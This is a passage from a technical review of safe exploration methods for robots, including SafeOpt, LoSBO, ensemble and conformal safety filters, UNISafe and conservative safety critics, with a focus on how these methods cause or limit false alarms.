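Because the older formulas gave such large values, programmers set *β* by hand. Fiedler and colleagues list published work that uses values of 2, 3 or 4, and in 2024 they knew of no implementation of SafeOpt that used a rigorous value. These choices keep the algorithm exploring, but the guarantee no longer applies.

To test whether this matters in practice, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a function with a norm of 10. With *β* = 2, it tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. With a rigorous *β* and the true norm, it tried none. With the same rigorous formula but an assumed norm of 2.5, 1,338 runs were unsafe.

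The paper also compared the methods on 100 random functions, again with 10,000 runs each. The final score below is the margin by which the recommended setting exceeds the threshold, as a percentage of the largest possible margin. LoSBO is the paper's own alternative to SafeOpt.

| Method | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
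| SafeOpt, *β* = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, true norm 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The 2,862 unsafe runs match the figure for the worst of the 100 functions. On average, the heuristic failed in about 4% of runs. The worst case is still the right measure, because the guarantee is a failure rate of at most 1% for each function separately, and an engineer has only one robot to tune. An assumed norm of 2.5 would seem to meet the 1% limit if judged only by the average, but it failed in 13% of runs on one function.

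False alarms kept some runs from starting. The experiments placed the starting points inside larger safe regions, so there were safe settings nearby to try, but SafeOpt failed to start in 30% of runs even with the true norm. Since *β* is at least as large as the norm, it was at least 10 in these runs. In the earlier example, with a mean 0.5 above the threshold, *β* = 10 would require 94 readings instead of ten to clear the alarm.

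### A norm that nobody can check

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that rigorous bounds are only slightly wider than the usual heuristic ones. That is a fair description of the 2021 tests, where the norm was 2 and *β* was between 4 and 5, but not of the functions with a norm of 10, for which the rigorous multiplier is at least five times the popular value of 2.

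More seriously, as Fiedler and colleagues also stress, an engineer has no way to find the norm. Mathematicians can express it in many ways, for instance as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation, but an engineer can't use any of these descriptions to turn knowledge of a robot into an upper limit on the norm. The guarantee needs such a limit, and methods based on a finite set of function values generally give only lower limits. Choosing a very high value to be safe doesn't work well either, as the runs with an assumed norm of 20 show.

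*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proposes estimating the norm from data during the search. An estimate that is too low can still lead to unsafe trials, and one that is too high can still make exploration overcautious or stop it early. The early estimates matter most, but they are based on the fewest readings.

### Replacing the norm with a limit on slope

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, does not use the Gaussian process for safety at all. It needs two numbers: the largest possible error *E* in a reading, and the steepest rate *L* at which the true score can change, called a *Lipschitz constant*. After a reading *y* at setting *x*, it certifies another setting *x*′ if

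*y* − *E* − *L* · *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*,

where *d* is the distance between the two settings. The proof takes two steps. The true score at *x* is at least *y* − *E*, and on the way to *x*′ it can drop by at most *L* times the distance. If both limits are correct, LoSBO never tries an unsafe setting.

The Gaussian process still decides which of the certified settings to try next. A poor value of *β* can now waste trials but can't cause an accident, so the engineer can tune it freely. In the tests, LoSBO with *β* = 2 was as safe as rigorous SafeOpt, almost always got started and reached the highest final score. Fiedler and colleagues have not proved that LoSBO always explores well, and they suspect that it fails on some unusual functions.

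A limit on slope also causes false alarms, because it has to cover the steepest part of the function and is too pessimistic everywhere else. Suppose a reading is 0.5 above the threshold, the noise is negligible and the slope limit *L* is 2. LoSBO certifies settings up to 0.25 away. If the score falls by only 0.5 per unit of distance, every setting up to 1 away is safe, and LoSBO raises false alarms for three quarters of that range.

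Repeating the reading does not help, but the agent can move to the edge of the certified range and take another reading there. If the true slope is *s*, each such step leaves a fraction 1 − *s*/*L* of the remaining distance to the real boundary. Covering 95% of the initial distance takes two steps when *L* is 10% above the true slope, five when it is twice the true slope, and 29 when it is ten times the true slope.

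In their experiments, which had 20 trials per run, Fiedler and colleagues set *L*, the limit on the function's slope, by measuring the steepest slope of the true function and adding 10%. An engineer with a real robot would have to use a rougher limit, which affects how much the comparison with SafeOpt proves. The table shows what happens to SafeOpt when the assumed norm is twice the true one, but there is no matching test of LoSBO with *L* doubled. The original SafeOpt also uses *L*, however, so LoSBO's only extra requirement is a limit on the noise. A slope also has a physical meaning, so an engineer may be able to get a limit on it from the laws of motion or a good simulator.

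Noise can also cause a false alarm after a trial. If the true score is barely above the threshold, a noisy reading can fall below it and trigger an emergency stop, although the setting was safe. To prevent this, Fiedler and colleagues set *E* to twice the largest possible error. This causes more false alarms before trials, because each reading now certifies a smaller range. If a setting's true score exceeds the threshold by less than the largest possible error, its reading cannot certify any neighbours, even when noise raises that reading as far as possible.

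### Unknown kernel settings

Even with the correct norm, SafeOpt's guarantee depends on the kernel, whose length-scale matters most in practice. At a distance of 0.3 from a single noise-free reading, the standard deviation is 0.55 if the length-scale is 0.5, and 0.95 if it is 0.2. A length-scale that is too long therefore makes the model overconfident about untried settings, while one that is too short causes false alarms.

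The 2021 experiments of Fiedler and colleagues tested models whose length-scale was too short or too long. When the true length-scale was 0.5 and the model used 0.2, the bounds never failed. A proof shows that the guarantee still holds for the squared exponential kernel when the model's length-scale is too short. When the true length-scale was 0.2 and the model used 0.5, the bounds failed more often than the permitted rate *δ* for 2 of the 50 functions at *δ* = 10%, and for 13 at *δ* = 0.01%. These failures appeared with only one of the two methods used to generate random functions, so testing with only the other method would have missed them.

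They also derived a bound that allows for a wrong kernel. It contained the true function every time, but it was 95 to 97 wide on average. With the usual scaling of the kernel, a function with a norm of 2 always stays between −2 and 2, so a bound this wide rules out nothing, and a safety check based on it would reject almost everything.

Programs usually pick the length-scale that fits the data best. With few readings, though, long and short length-scales can fit about equally well, and the best fit may be too long. In *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022) instead compute a range of length-scales that contains the true one with 95% probability, given the data and an initial assumption about which values are likely. They then use the standard deviation computed with the shortest length-scale in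 the range.

They tested this on several datasets by counting how often a new reading fell outside the bound. With 850 readings from a robot arm with 21 inputs, the ordinary method failed for 98% of new readings, a method that averages over many possible kernel settings failed for 76%, and their method failed for 8%. With 10,000 readings, the ordinary method still failed for 97% and theirs for 1%. The gap was much smaller on a dataset of Boston house prices. Even with 450 data points to learn from, their method failed for 35% of new ones and the ordinary method for 48%.

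None of these bounds carried a guarantee, because the theoretical multiplier was again too large to use and Capone and colleagues instead set *β* = 2 for all the methods. In their notation the multiplier is the square root of *β*, so the bounds extend only 1.41 standard deviations from the mean. Even with perfectly calibrated predictions, normally distributed errors would exceed these bounds 16% of the time. The ordinary method's 98% is far worse, so its standard deviations were clearly much too small. However, the comparison counts only failures, which any method can reduce by widening its bounds, and does not show how many safe actions the wider bounds would reject.

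### Tighter bounds from 2025 and 2026

Some of the excess width comes from the proofs, and newer proofs remove part of it. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) improves several earlier results, including that of Chowdhury and Gopalan, by up to a factor of two. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) assumes a limit on the total size of the noise. Its bounds are much narrower than the standard ones when there are few readings, which is when false alarms are most common, but wider when there are many. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to functions with several outputs, such as the position and speed of a robot.

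The standard bound is also wider than necessary because it multiplies the whole standard deviation by the sum of the norm and the noise term. At points far from every reading, the predicted mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A function with a norm of 2 can't differ from that mean by more than 2, yet the standard bound with *β* = 4.45 allows an error of 4.45. The extra 2.45 allows for noise in readings that have almost no influence at those points.

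Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, avoid this by calculating the error from missing data and the error from noise separately. They tested the resulting bound on a simulated controller that must keep the next state above a limit despite an unknown term in the dynamics. At 1,000 test points, they checked whether the controller could find a command it could show is safe. The task's equations guarantee that a safe command exists at every point in the tested range, so each failure to find one was a false alarm. The new bound caused far fewer false alarms than the standard one. A 2021 bound by Fiedler and colleagues for readings at fixed points did very slightly better with few readings, but the new bound overtook it as data accumulated. The new bound still requires a known limit on the norm.

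The proof by Teutsch and colleagues also treats the tested points as fixed, whereas SafeOpt chooses each point after seeing the earlier readings. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, prove that this difference can matter. If the points are fixed in advance and the kernel meets suitable conditions, the multiplier only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of readings. They then construct a kernel and a rule that picks each new point in response to the noise in earlier readings. Under this rule, with a probability of at least 6/11, the error at one particular point grows in proportion to the square root of the information gain, as the standard formula allows. For that kernel, *β* therefore can't be made much smaller if the bound has to hold however the agent chooses its points. It is not yet known whether the same is true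 of the squared exponential kernel.

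## How do neural networks estimate uncertainty, and where do they overstate danger?

Unlike a Gaussian process, a neural network doesn't compare each new input with its training data. It turns a camera image or sensor readings into a prediction that doesn't show how well the training data support it. Researchers still use neural networks in safety checks because the networks can handle inputs such as images, for which a suitable Gaussian process kernel is hard to find. They usually estimate uncertainty by training several networks and measuring how much the predictions differ. This estimate has no guarantee, and it can be too high for safe actions and too low for dangerous ones.

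### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

An *ensemble* is a group of networks that learn the same task. Each starts with different random weights and sees the data in a different order. Training pushes the networks towards the same answer where data are plentiful, but they may settle on different answers where data are scarce, because many answers fit.

Suppose five networks predict the collision risk of a driving command. For a familiar command, they predict 2%, 3%, 2%, 4% and 3%. For an unfamiliar one, they predict 1%, 30%, 5%, 45% and 4%, with a mean of 17% and a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If the limit is 20%, a check that uses only the mean allows the unfamiliar command. A check that adds one standard deviation to the mean gets about 34% and blocks the command, which is a false alarm if the true risk is 4%.

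*Bootstrapping* makes the networks differ more by training each on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the records, so a rare event appears in the training data of some networks but not others. *Dropout* needs only one network and randomly switches off some of its units during training, originally to prevent overfitting. *Monte Carlo dropout* keeps doing this after training, so repeated predictions for the same input vary, and their spread serves as the uncertainty estimate.

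In 2018, Lütjens, Everett and How, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, combined bootstrapping and dropout in a simulated robot that has to avoid a moving pedestrian. The networks predict a collision probability *P* for each possible movement, and the robot chooses the movement with the lowest value of

*λ*ᵥ · Var(*P*) + *λ*꜀ · E(*P*) + *λ*₉ · *t*,

where E(*P*) is the mean prediction, Var(*P*) its variance, *t* the time to the goal, and each *λ* a weight. Uncertainty here adds to the price of a movement instead of triggering an alarm, so the robot can still choose an uncertain movement if the others are worse.

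The total variance averaged 0.36 in situations like those in training, 0.82 when the sensors became noisy, and 2.41 when the robot could not see the pedestrian's position. In three of four unfamiliar situations, the robot had fewer collisions than a version that ignored uncertainty. In another test, the robot had trained with cooperative pedestrians and then met uncooperative ones, but its uncertainty did not rise significantly. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that the networks may have generalised well enough, or that dropout underestimated the uncertainty.

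Penalising uncertainty also discouraged exploration. In a task with an obstacle close to the starting point, a constant penalty led to a policy that crashed in 80% of runs. The robot learned a better policy when the penalty started negative, which rewards uncertain movements, and increased later. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a real robot trained this way would take its greatest risks early in training, when it had learned the least.

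### Why disagreement is unreliable far from the data

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that neither ensembles nor dropout compares a new input with the training inputs. An ensemble detects an unfamiliar input only if its members happen to make different predictions for it, and engineers have to test whether they do.

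*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the amount of disagreement can depend on how the networks were trained. One of its examples is a linear model with more weights than data points, which predicts *x*ᵀ*w* for an input *x*. Training changes the weights *w* only in directions that the data cover. In all other directions, the weights keep their random starting values. If those values have a standard deviation of *α*, the ensemble's predictions for *x* have a standard deviation of

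*α* · ‖*x*⊥‖,

where *x*⊥ is the part of *x* that lies outside the directions in the data. Doubling *α* doubles the disagreement, although the data and the environment are unchanged.

In this example, disagreement still shows which inputs are unfamiliar, because it is zero when the data cover *x* completely. But its size is arbitrary. For a fixed alarm threshold, a large *α* causes alarms for inputs that differ only slightly from the data, and a small *α* causes hardly any.

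The models in an ensemble can also agree when they are wrong. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that ensembles of graph neural networks, which process data about connected objects, kept agreeing when the data shifted and their errors grew. A safety check that relied on disagreement in such an ensemble would fail to raise alarms when it should.

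*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports a more favourable result, with the disagreement in an ensemble close in size to a separate statistical estimate of the uncertainty caused by random training. The correlation between the two was about 0.95. Random training contributed more to the total uncertainty than the choice of training data did, so the paper suggests that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would. Adding members makes the ensemble's average prediction more stable but leaves the spread between members about the same, so it helps a check that uses the average but does little for one that uses the spread.

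### How a threshold turns an estimate into an alarm

Since the raw size of the disagreement means little, engineers set the alarm threshold using held-out data, which the networks have not seen in training. *Recalibration* rescales the uncertainty to match the errors on these data. For example, if the networks' 90% intervals contain only 70% of the held-out outcomes, an engineer can widen all the intervals by the same factor until they contain 90%. The intervals are then right on average, but they may still be too narrow for unfamiliar inputs and too wide for familiar ones, and intervals that are too wide cause false alarms.

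*Conformal prediction* sets the threshold by ranking the scores of held-out examples. Suppose a safety critic gives each action a danger score, and an engineer has the scores of 99 held-out actions that turned out to be unsafe. The engineer sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. A new unsafe action is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it scores below the threshold is at most 5%. This bound holds even if the critic is inaccurate, as long as the new action and the held-out ones are *exchangeable*, which they are if they come independently from the same source.

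The guarantee therefore limits missed alarms but not false ones. A critic that scored actions at random would also miss only 5% of unsafe actions, but it would block 95% of safe ones. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on unsafe actions and note that a worse classifier has the same guarantee but typically blocks more safe actions. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) also targets missed alarms. Its threshold is meant to trigger the fallback policy whenever a robot's planned movement is likely to spill a bottle.

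An engineer could instead limit false alarms by calibrating on 99 safe actions and setting the alarm threshold at their fifth-highest score. At most 5% of new safe actions would then cause an alarm, but this would not limit missed alarms. A single threshold cannot guarantee low rates of both errors unless the critic separates safe from unsafe actions well.

Mootz and colleagues measure how well a given description of the world allows safe actions to be separated from hazardous ones. They group similar situations and actions into cells and consider a filter that either allows or blocks everything in a cell. To catch every recorded hazard, this filter has to block every cell that contains one. If a cell holds 40 safe actions and one hazard, catching the hazard causes 40 false alarms. They define the *overlap* as the share of all safe actions that lie in cells with a hazard. This is the lowest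 false-alarm rate this kind of filter can reach on the data without missing a hazard.

Some conformal methods ignore overly cautious errors. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) counts an error only if the filter rates a state as safer than it is, so underestimates of safety, which cause false alarms, count as zero. The paper also notes that a filter can undermine its own guarantee by intervening, because the robot may then visit different states from those in the held-out data, and the two sets of states would no longer be exchangeable.

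In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) adjust the safety filter's threshold while the robot operates. After each step, the filter compares its safety prediction with a new estimate based on the next observation. If the prediction overestimated safety, this counts as an error and the filter becomes stricter. Otherwise, it becomes slightly more lenient. If the target error rate is 5%, 19 steps without an error cancel out one error. In the long run, the error rate approaches the target even if conditions change. This method can relax a filter that has been too cautious, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms. The errors are also measured against the filter's own learned estimate of safety, which may be wrong.

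### UNISafe: treating the unfamiliar as a failure

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) combines an ensemble with a conformal threshold in a filter called UNISafe. The filter relies on a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a short description and predicts how each action will change that description. These predictions can be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. In one example, a simulated car drives into a dangerous region that is missing from the training data, and the world model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place.

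UNISafe therefore treats unfamiliar transitions as failures, like collisions. An ensemble of five or ten networks predicts the next description, and each network also estimates the noise in its prediction. UNISafe subtracts this noise from the total uncertainty, which leaves the disagreement between the networks. If the disagreement exceeds the threshold, the transition counts as a failure. A safety critic then learns to identify states from which the robot can no longer avoid either kind of failure, and the filter raises an alarm if the next action would lead to one of them.

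For the simulated car, Seo and colleagues set the threshold using 500 held-out trajectories. For each trajectory, they found the level of disagreement that only 5% of its steps exceed. They used the 476th lowest of these 500 levels as the threshold. A new trajectory from the same source has at least a 95% chance of having no more than 5% of its steps above the threshold.

This limits one kind of false alarm, mistaking a familiar transition for an unfamiliar one. But UNISafe is designed to count unfamiliar actions as failures, even when they are safe. Huriot and colleagues criticise it for this, saying it can be overly conservative and keep a robot out of safe but unseen regions.

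In the first test, the training data consisted of 1,000 safe trajectories, with no examples of the forbidden area. Because the car's equations of motion are known, Seo and colleagues could compute which states are truly safe and count both kinds of error.

| Filter | Safe states rejected | Unsafe states accepted |
|---|---|---|
| UNISafe, calibrated threshold | 7% | 5% |
| UNISafe, stricter threshold | 15% | 4% |
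| UNISafe, looser threshold | 2% | 57% |
| Ensemble spread, noise not separated | 12% | 3% |
| Predicted noise only | 22% | 12% |

The stricter threshold doubled the false alarms and reduced missed alarms by only one percentage point. The looser one removed most false alarms but missed more than half of the unsafe states. The calibrated threshold was a good compromise here, but the conformal guarantee does not ensure one, because the calibration used no unsafe examples.

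In a second test, the car had to avoid an obstacle in the centre of a map. It could do so safely by driving off the map, but the model was highly uncertain there. To avoid excessive caution, Seo and colleagues switched off the penalty for unfamiliarity outside the map. This required the car's true position, which a robot with only a camera would not have.

In the same test, the uncertainty estimate helped when the data included few random trajectories. With 1,000 expert trajectories that stayed out of danger and 50 random ones, UNISafe accepted 5% of unsafe states, compared with 30% for the same kind of filter without the uncertainty estimate. With 500 random trajectories, the two filters were equally accurate.

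On harder tasks, Seo and colleagues could no longer count false alarms. They had a simulated robot arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Without a filter, the arm failed in 41% of runs. The filter without an uncertainty estimate reduced failures to 30% and intervened 7% of the time. UNISafe reduced them to 20% but intervened 38% of the time, and 8% of runs timed out, up from 1%. With an uncertainty estimate that did not separate out noise, 18% of runs failed and 28% timed out. Some of those interventions were probably needless, but the results do not show how many.

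A test on a real robot playing Jenga shows even less about false alarms. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded attempts that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed again in 8% of them with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter that ignored uncertainty. Since every recording ended in a collapse, the test mainly measures missed alarms.

For the block task, Seo and colleagues also tried training the critic to be pessimistic about actions outside the data instead of using an uncertainty estimate. One such filter intervened 55% of the time, but the arm still failed in 41% of runs, as often as with no filter.

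### How a conservative critic overstates danger

Bharadhwaj and colleagues had introduced this kind of pessimism for safety critics in 2020. An ordinary critic adjusts its prediction *Q* towards a target *y*, which combines the observed outcome with the critic's own prediction for the next state. The conservative critic minimises

*α* · (average *Q* of recorded actions − average *Q* of the policy's actions) + ½ · average (*Q* − *y*)².

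The first part raises the predicted risk of actions that the current policy would choose, and lowers that of actions in the data. If the critic could set the value of each action separately, the minimum would be at

*Q* = *y* + *α* · (*p*/*q* − 1),

where *p* is how often the policy chooses the action in a given state and *q* is how often the data contain it there.

Suppose an action has a target risk of 2% and *α* is 0.05. If the policy chooses the action as often as it appears in the data, the critic predicts 2%. If the policy chooses it five times as often as it appears in the data, the critic predicts 22%, which causes a false alarm if the limit is 20%. The extra 20 percentage points depend on how unusual the action is in the data rather than how dangerous it is. A real network can't set each value separately, so an increase for one action also affects similar actions.

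Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of failure after each policy update. Overestimating the risk by more makes this guarantee stronger, and the bound does not account for false alarms.

The alarm threshold makes the agent even more cautious. It equals (1 − *γ*) times the difference between the permitted failure rate and the failure rate in the previous round of training, where *γ* is the discount factor that gives later steps less weight. With *γ* = 0.99, a permitted rate of 3% and a previous rate of 1%, the agent accepts only actions with a predicted risk of at most 0.02%. If the previous rate was 3%, the threshold is zero, and any action with a positive predicted risk triggers an alarm.

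In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method cut failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. An ensemble critic also brought failures close to zero, but later in training. Even with pessimism and a permitted failure rate of zero, the agent failed quite often at first because the critic was still inaccurate.

Overestimation can also make it harder for the policy to improve. The policy changes in small steps, following the slope of the predicted reward minus *λ* times the predicted cost, where the weight *λ* rises while costs exceed the budget. Suppose steering left has a true cost of 0 and steering right a cost of 10. An accurate critic gives the policy a reason to steer left. If the critic predicts a cost of 12 for both, the slope of the predicted cost is zero, and increasing *λ* doesn't help. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue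 that conservative critics often have this problem because they raise predicted costs across wide areas and blur the boundary between dangerous and unfamiliar actions.

### The Uncertain Safety Critic

Bethell and colleagues propose a critic that is pessimistic mainly where it is uncertain. It measures uncertainty with an *influence score*, which is high if a small change to a training example would greatly change the critic's weights. Let *g* be the gradient of the critic's prediction for an example, which records how the prediction responds to each weight. The score is

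*u* = *g*ᵀ(Σ *g*ᵢ*g*ᵢᵀ + *δI*)⁻¹*g*,

where the sum covers the current batch of training examples, and *δI* is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. The formula resembles the one for the standard deviation of a Gaussian process, and it brings back the comparison with data that ensembles lack. However, it compares the example only with the current batch and not with everything the agent has seen.

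If 100 examples in the batch have the same gradient and the others are unrelated, each of the 100 has a score of about 0.01. An example whose gradient is unlike any other in the batch has a score close to 1. The critic converts the score into a weight, log(1 + *u*), and doubles it if the example's predicted cost is above the batch average. The common examples have a weight of about 0.01, or 0.02 if doubled, and the unusual one has a weight of about 0.69, or 1.39 if doubled.

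This weight multiplies a pessimistic term in the critic's loss, next to the usual error (*Q* − *y*)². The term compares the recorded action with randomly chosen alternatives. According to the text, the loss is higher when the alternatives look safer than the recorded action, which would push the alternatives' predicted costs up. But the printed formula contains log Σ exp *z*(*a*′) − *z*(*a*), where *z* is the standardised predicted cost, *a* the recorded action and *a*′ an alternative. Minimising this pushes the alternatives' predicted costs down, whereas the loss of Bharadhwaj and colleagues pushes up the predicted costs of the policy's own actions. The mismatch between text and formula may be just a sign error in the paper, but it is worth checking the code before using the method.

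With the pessimistic term alone, the critic could permanently overestimate costs in rarely visited areas. A *refinement step* therefore re-estimates the costs of the most uncertain examples in each batch from nearby examples with low uncertainty, giving closer neighbours more weight. If one neighbour has a cost of 0 at distance 1 and another has a cost of 4 at distance 3, their weights are ¾ and ¼, and the estimate is 1. The critic's prediction then moves towards this estimate, with a penalty for changing too much at once. The step can remove false alarms without any new trials, but it assumes that costs vary smoothly, so the estimate will be too low if a small hazard lies between two safe neighbours.

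### Do the results support the claims?

Bethell and colleagues report that their uncertain critic reduces the error in predicted cost gradients by about 83% and safety violations by about 40%. The gradient figure comes from CarGoal2, a simulated task in which a car has to reach a goal among 20 hazards. The error was 0.10 for the uncertain critic, 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 1.95 for a conservative critic, a reduction of 83% relative to the ordinary critic and 95% relative to the conservative one. This is good evidence that the uncertain critic gives the policy more accurate gradients, though from only one task. The conservative critic had the lower error on a measure of how well the critics separate hazardous from safe areas, at 0.04 against 0.08. Bethell and colleagues did not count how many safe actions each critic rejected.

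In a shorter conference version of the paper, Bethell and colleagues (2026) state that the uncertain critic reduced costs on CarButton1 by nearly 40% relative to an agent with no safety mechanism. In this task, the car has to press the correct button while avoiding hazards and wrong buttons. The average cost during training fell from 9.50 to about 6.0, or by 37%, but the conservative critic did slightly better, at 5.57, and both exceeded the budget of 5. On CarButton2, which has more hazards, the uncertain critic's cost was 6.32 and the conservative critic's was 6.49. The uncertain critic stayed within the budget on two of the six tasks.

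Its advantage over the conservative critic is clearer in how often the trained car completed the button tasks. Bethell and colleagues tested each method in ten runs per task, again with a cost budget of 5.

| Method | CarButton1: success | CarButton1: cost | CarButton2: success | CarButton2: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 90% | 71.4 | 100% | 31.3 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 100% | 43.7 | 100% | 47.3 |
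| Ordinary critic | 50% | 0.0 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Conservative critic | 70% | 7.9 | 80% | 14.1 |
| Uncertain critic, no refinement | 100% | 22.2 | 100% | 24.0 |
| Uncertain critic | 100% | 15.9 | 100% | 13.6 |

The uncertain critic succeeded in every run, but its costs were about three times the budget. On CarButton1, its costs were also twice the conservative critic's, so part of its success may come from taking more risk. On CarButton2, it succeeded more often at about the same cost, which is better evidence that it avoided needless caution. Constrained policy optimisation, an older method that limits the predicted cost of each policy update, also succeeded in every run, but at much higher cost.

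With ten runs per task, chance could explain some of the difference. If the conservative and uncertain critics were equally good, all three failures on CarButton1 would occur in the conservative critic's runs about 11% of the time, and both failures on CarButton2 about 24% of the time. The probability of both is about 2.5%, so together the two tasks are moderate evidence of a real difference.

The refinement step seems to have made the agent more careful on CarButton1 and CarButton2 by improving its cost estimates, although its purpose is to make the agent less wary of unfamiliar areas. Adding the step cut the cost from 22.2 to 15.9 on CarButton1 and from 24.0 to 13.6 on CarButton2, but it also lowered the reward on both tasks. The agent succeeded in every run with or without it.

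## What does the agent do when an alarm sounds, and what does it learn from it?

When an alarm blocks an action, the agent has to do something else. If the alarm was false, the agent can lose anything from a fraction of one step's reward to all the reward it could still have earned in the episode, depending on what it does instead. The agent also learns from the record of what happened, so if that record includes a penalty for the false alarm, the agent learns to avoid a safe action.

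### Responses and their costs

Suppose an agent can earn 1 point per step in a 100-step episode, and a false alarm sounds after 20 steps. Suppose also that the next-best permitted action earns 0.5 points, a slightly altered version of the proposed action earns 0.9, and the fallback policy earns 0.3 per step.

| Response | What happens | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Another permitted action | The agent picks again from the actions that pass the check | 0.5 |
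| Projection | The filter executes the permitted action closest to the proposed one | 0.1 |
| Fallback for ten steps | A cautious policy takes over, then hands back control | 7 |
| Fallback for the rest of the episode | The cautious policy keeps control | 56 |
| Emergency stop | The episode ends and the agent starts again | 80 |
| Block by a person or a learned imitation | The blocker substitutes a safe action | 0.5, plus the person's time |

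The two least disruptive responses can set the agent back more than this if the substitute leads it away from its goal. They also need at least one action to pass the check, so most methods keep a fallback policy or an emergency stop in reserve. Wendl and colleagues' race car, for example, switches to its fallback policy when the predicted total cost exceeds the budget.

### Moving the action to the nearest permitted one

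*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) combines projection with a fallback policy. *V* is the fallback policy's expected total cost from a given state under the worst model in the confidence set. The filter executes the action closest to the agent's proposal among those that keep the worst-case expected *V* of the next state at or below a limit *ξ*. To find the worst case, it writes the next state as *μ* + *βση* plus noise and picks the *η* between −1 and 1 that gives the highest expected *V*. If the current state's *V* is already above *ξ*, the fallback policy takes over until *V* has dropped again.

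For a simpler example of projection, suppose a rover stands 10 metres from a cliff and must stay at least 1 metre away from it. According to the model, a command to drive *u* metres moves the rover *u* metres, give or take 20%. In the worst case it moves 1.2*u*, so the longest permitted command is 9/1.2 = 7.5 metres. If the agent proposes 8 metres and the rover would have moved exactly that far, the alarm is false, but the filter shortens the drive by only half a metre. Projection hinders the agent more when it proposes driving through a gap and the nearest permitted action is to stop in front of it. The same small correction at every step keeps the rover from ever getting through.

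Curi and colleagues tested their filter on two simulated tasks, with 100 episodes each. In the first, an aircraft has to raise its pitch angle towards a limit without exceeding it. The filter was the only one of four methods that never broke the limit, and it earned about as much reward as the others. In the second, a running robot has to keep its average speed below a limit. The filter again never broke the limit, and it earned slightly less reward than the two methods that broke it but more than the other method that stayed within it. The robot's fallback policy could be to do nothing, since the robot then stops, but the aircraft needed a learned fallback policy.

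Curi and colleagues do not count how often the filter changed an action. The only sign of false alarms in these tests is therefore the lost reward, which also includes reward lost to correct alarms.

### Certifying a plan with several models

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that checks a whole plan instead of a single step. The algorithm builds on model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, executes the first step and then plans again. It searches for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one the agent proposed. Each of five neural networks predicts a *tube*, a band of states around the planned path that allows for uncertainty. Every tube has to stay within the safety limits and end in a *terminal set*, a region from which a cautious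 controller can keep the system safe.

The agent rejects a plan if even one of its five networks rejects it. If each network wrongly rejected a safe plan 5% of the time, independently of the others, the agent would reject it 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% of the time. Networks that share training data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real increase is probably smaller. In the tests, larger ensembles led to fewer violations, but Gronauer and colleagues warn that larger ensembles also make the agent more conservative.

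When the search finds no acceptable plan, the agent follows the rest of its last successful plan, which ends in the terminal set. If the search keeps failing until that plan runs out, the algorithm replaces the hard safety limits with penalties. A long run of false alarms can therefore weaken the safety check.

The search failed on at most 2% of steps in most tasks, but on about 39% in the worst case, a task with a two-jointed robot arm. These are not false-alarm rates, because some failures may have reflected real danger and the figures leave out steps on which the search succeeded but changed a safe action.

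A false alarm also restricts later plans. The algorithm estimates the terminal set as the smallest convex region containing every state where the search has succeeded, so a safe state where the search failed does not help enlarge the set.

### Stopping the episode

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) proposes the MASE algorithm. For each action, MASE predicts a cost *μ* that is within *Γ* of the true cost *g* with high probability. It permits the action if *μ* + *Γ* ≤ *b*, where *b* is the current limit, and the agent chooses among the permitted actions. If the agent reaches a state with no permitted action, MASE triggers an emergency stop, which ends the episode early and returns the agent to the start. The stop has to be possible from every state, which is more realistic for a robot that a person can pick up than for a helicopter in flight.

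The last action before the stop receives a reward of −*c*/*Γ*, where *c* is a constant and *Γ* is the smallest uncertainty among the actions in the new state. Dividing by *Γ* makes the penalty smaller when the model's uncertainty is high and a false alarm is therefore more likely.

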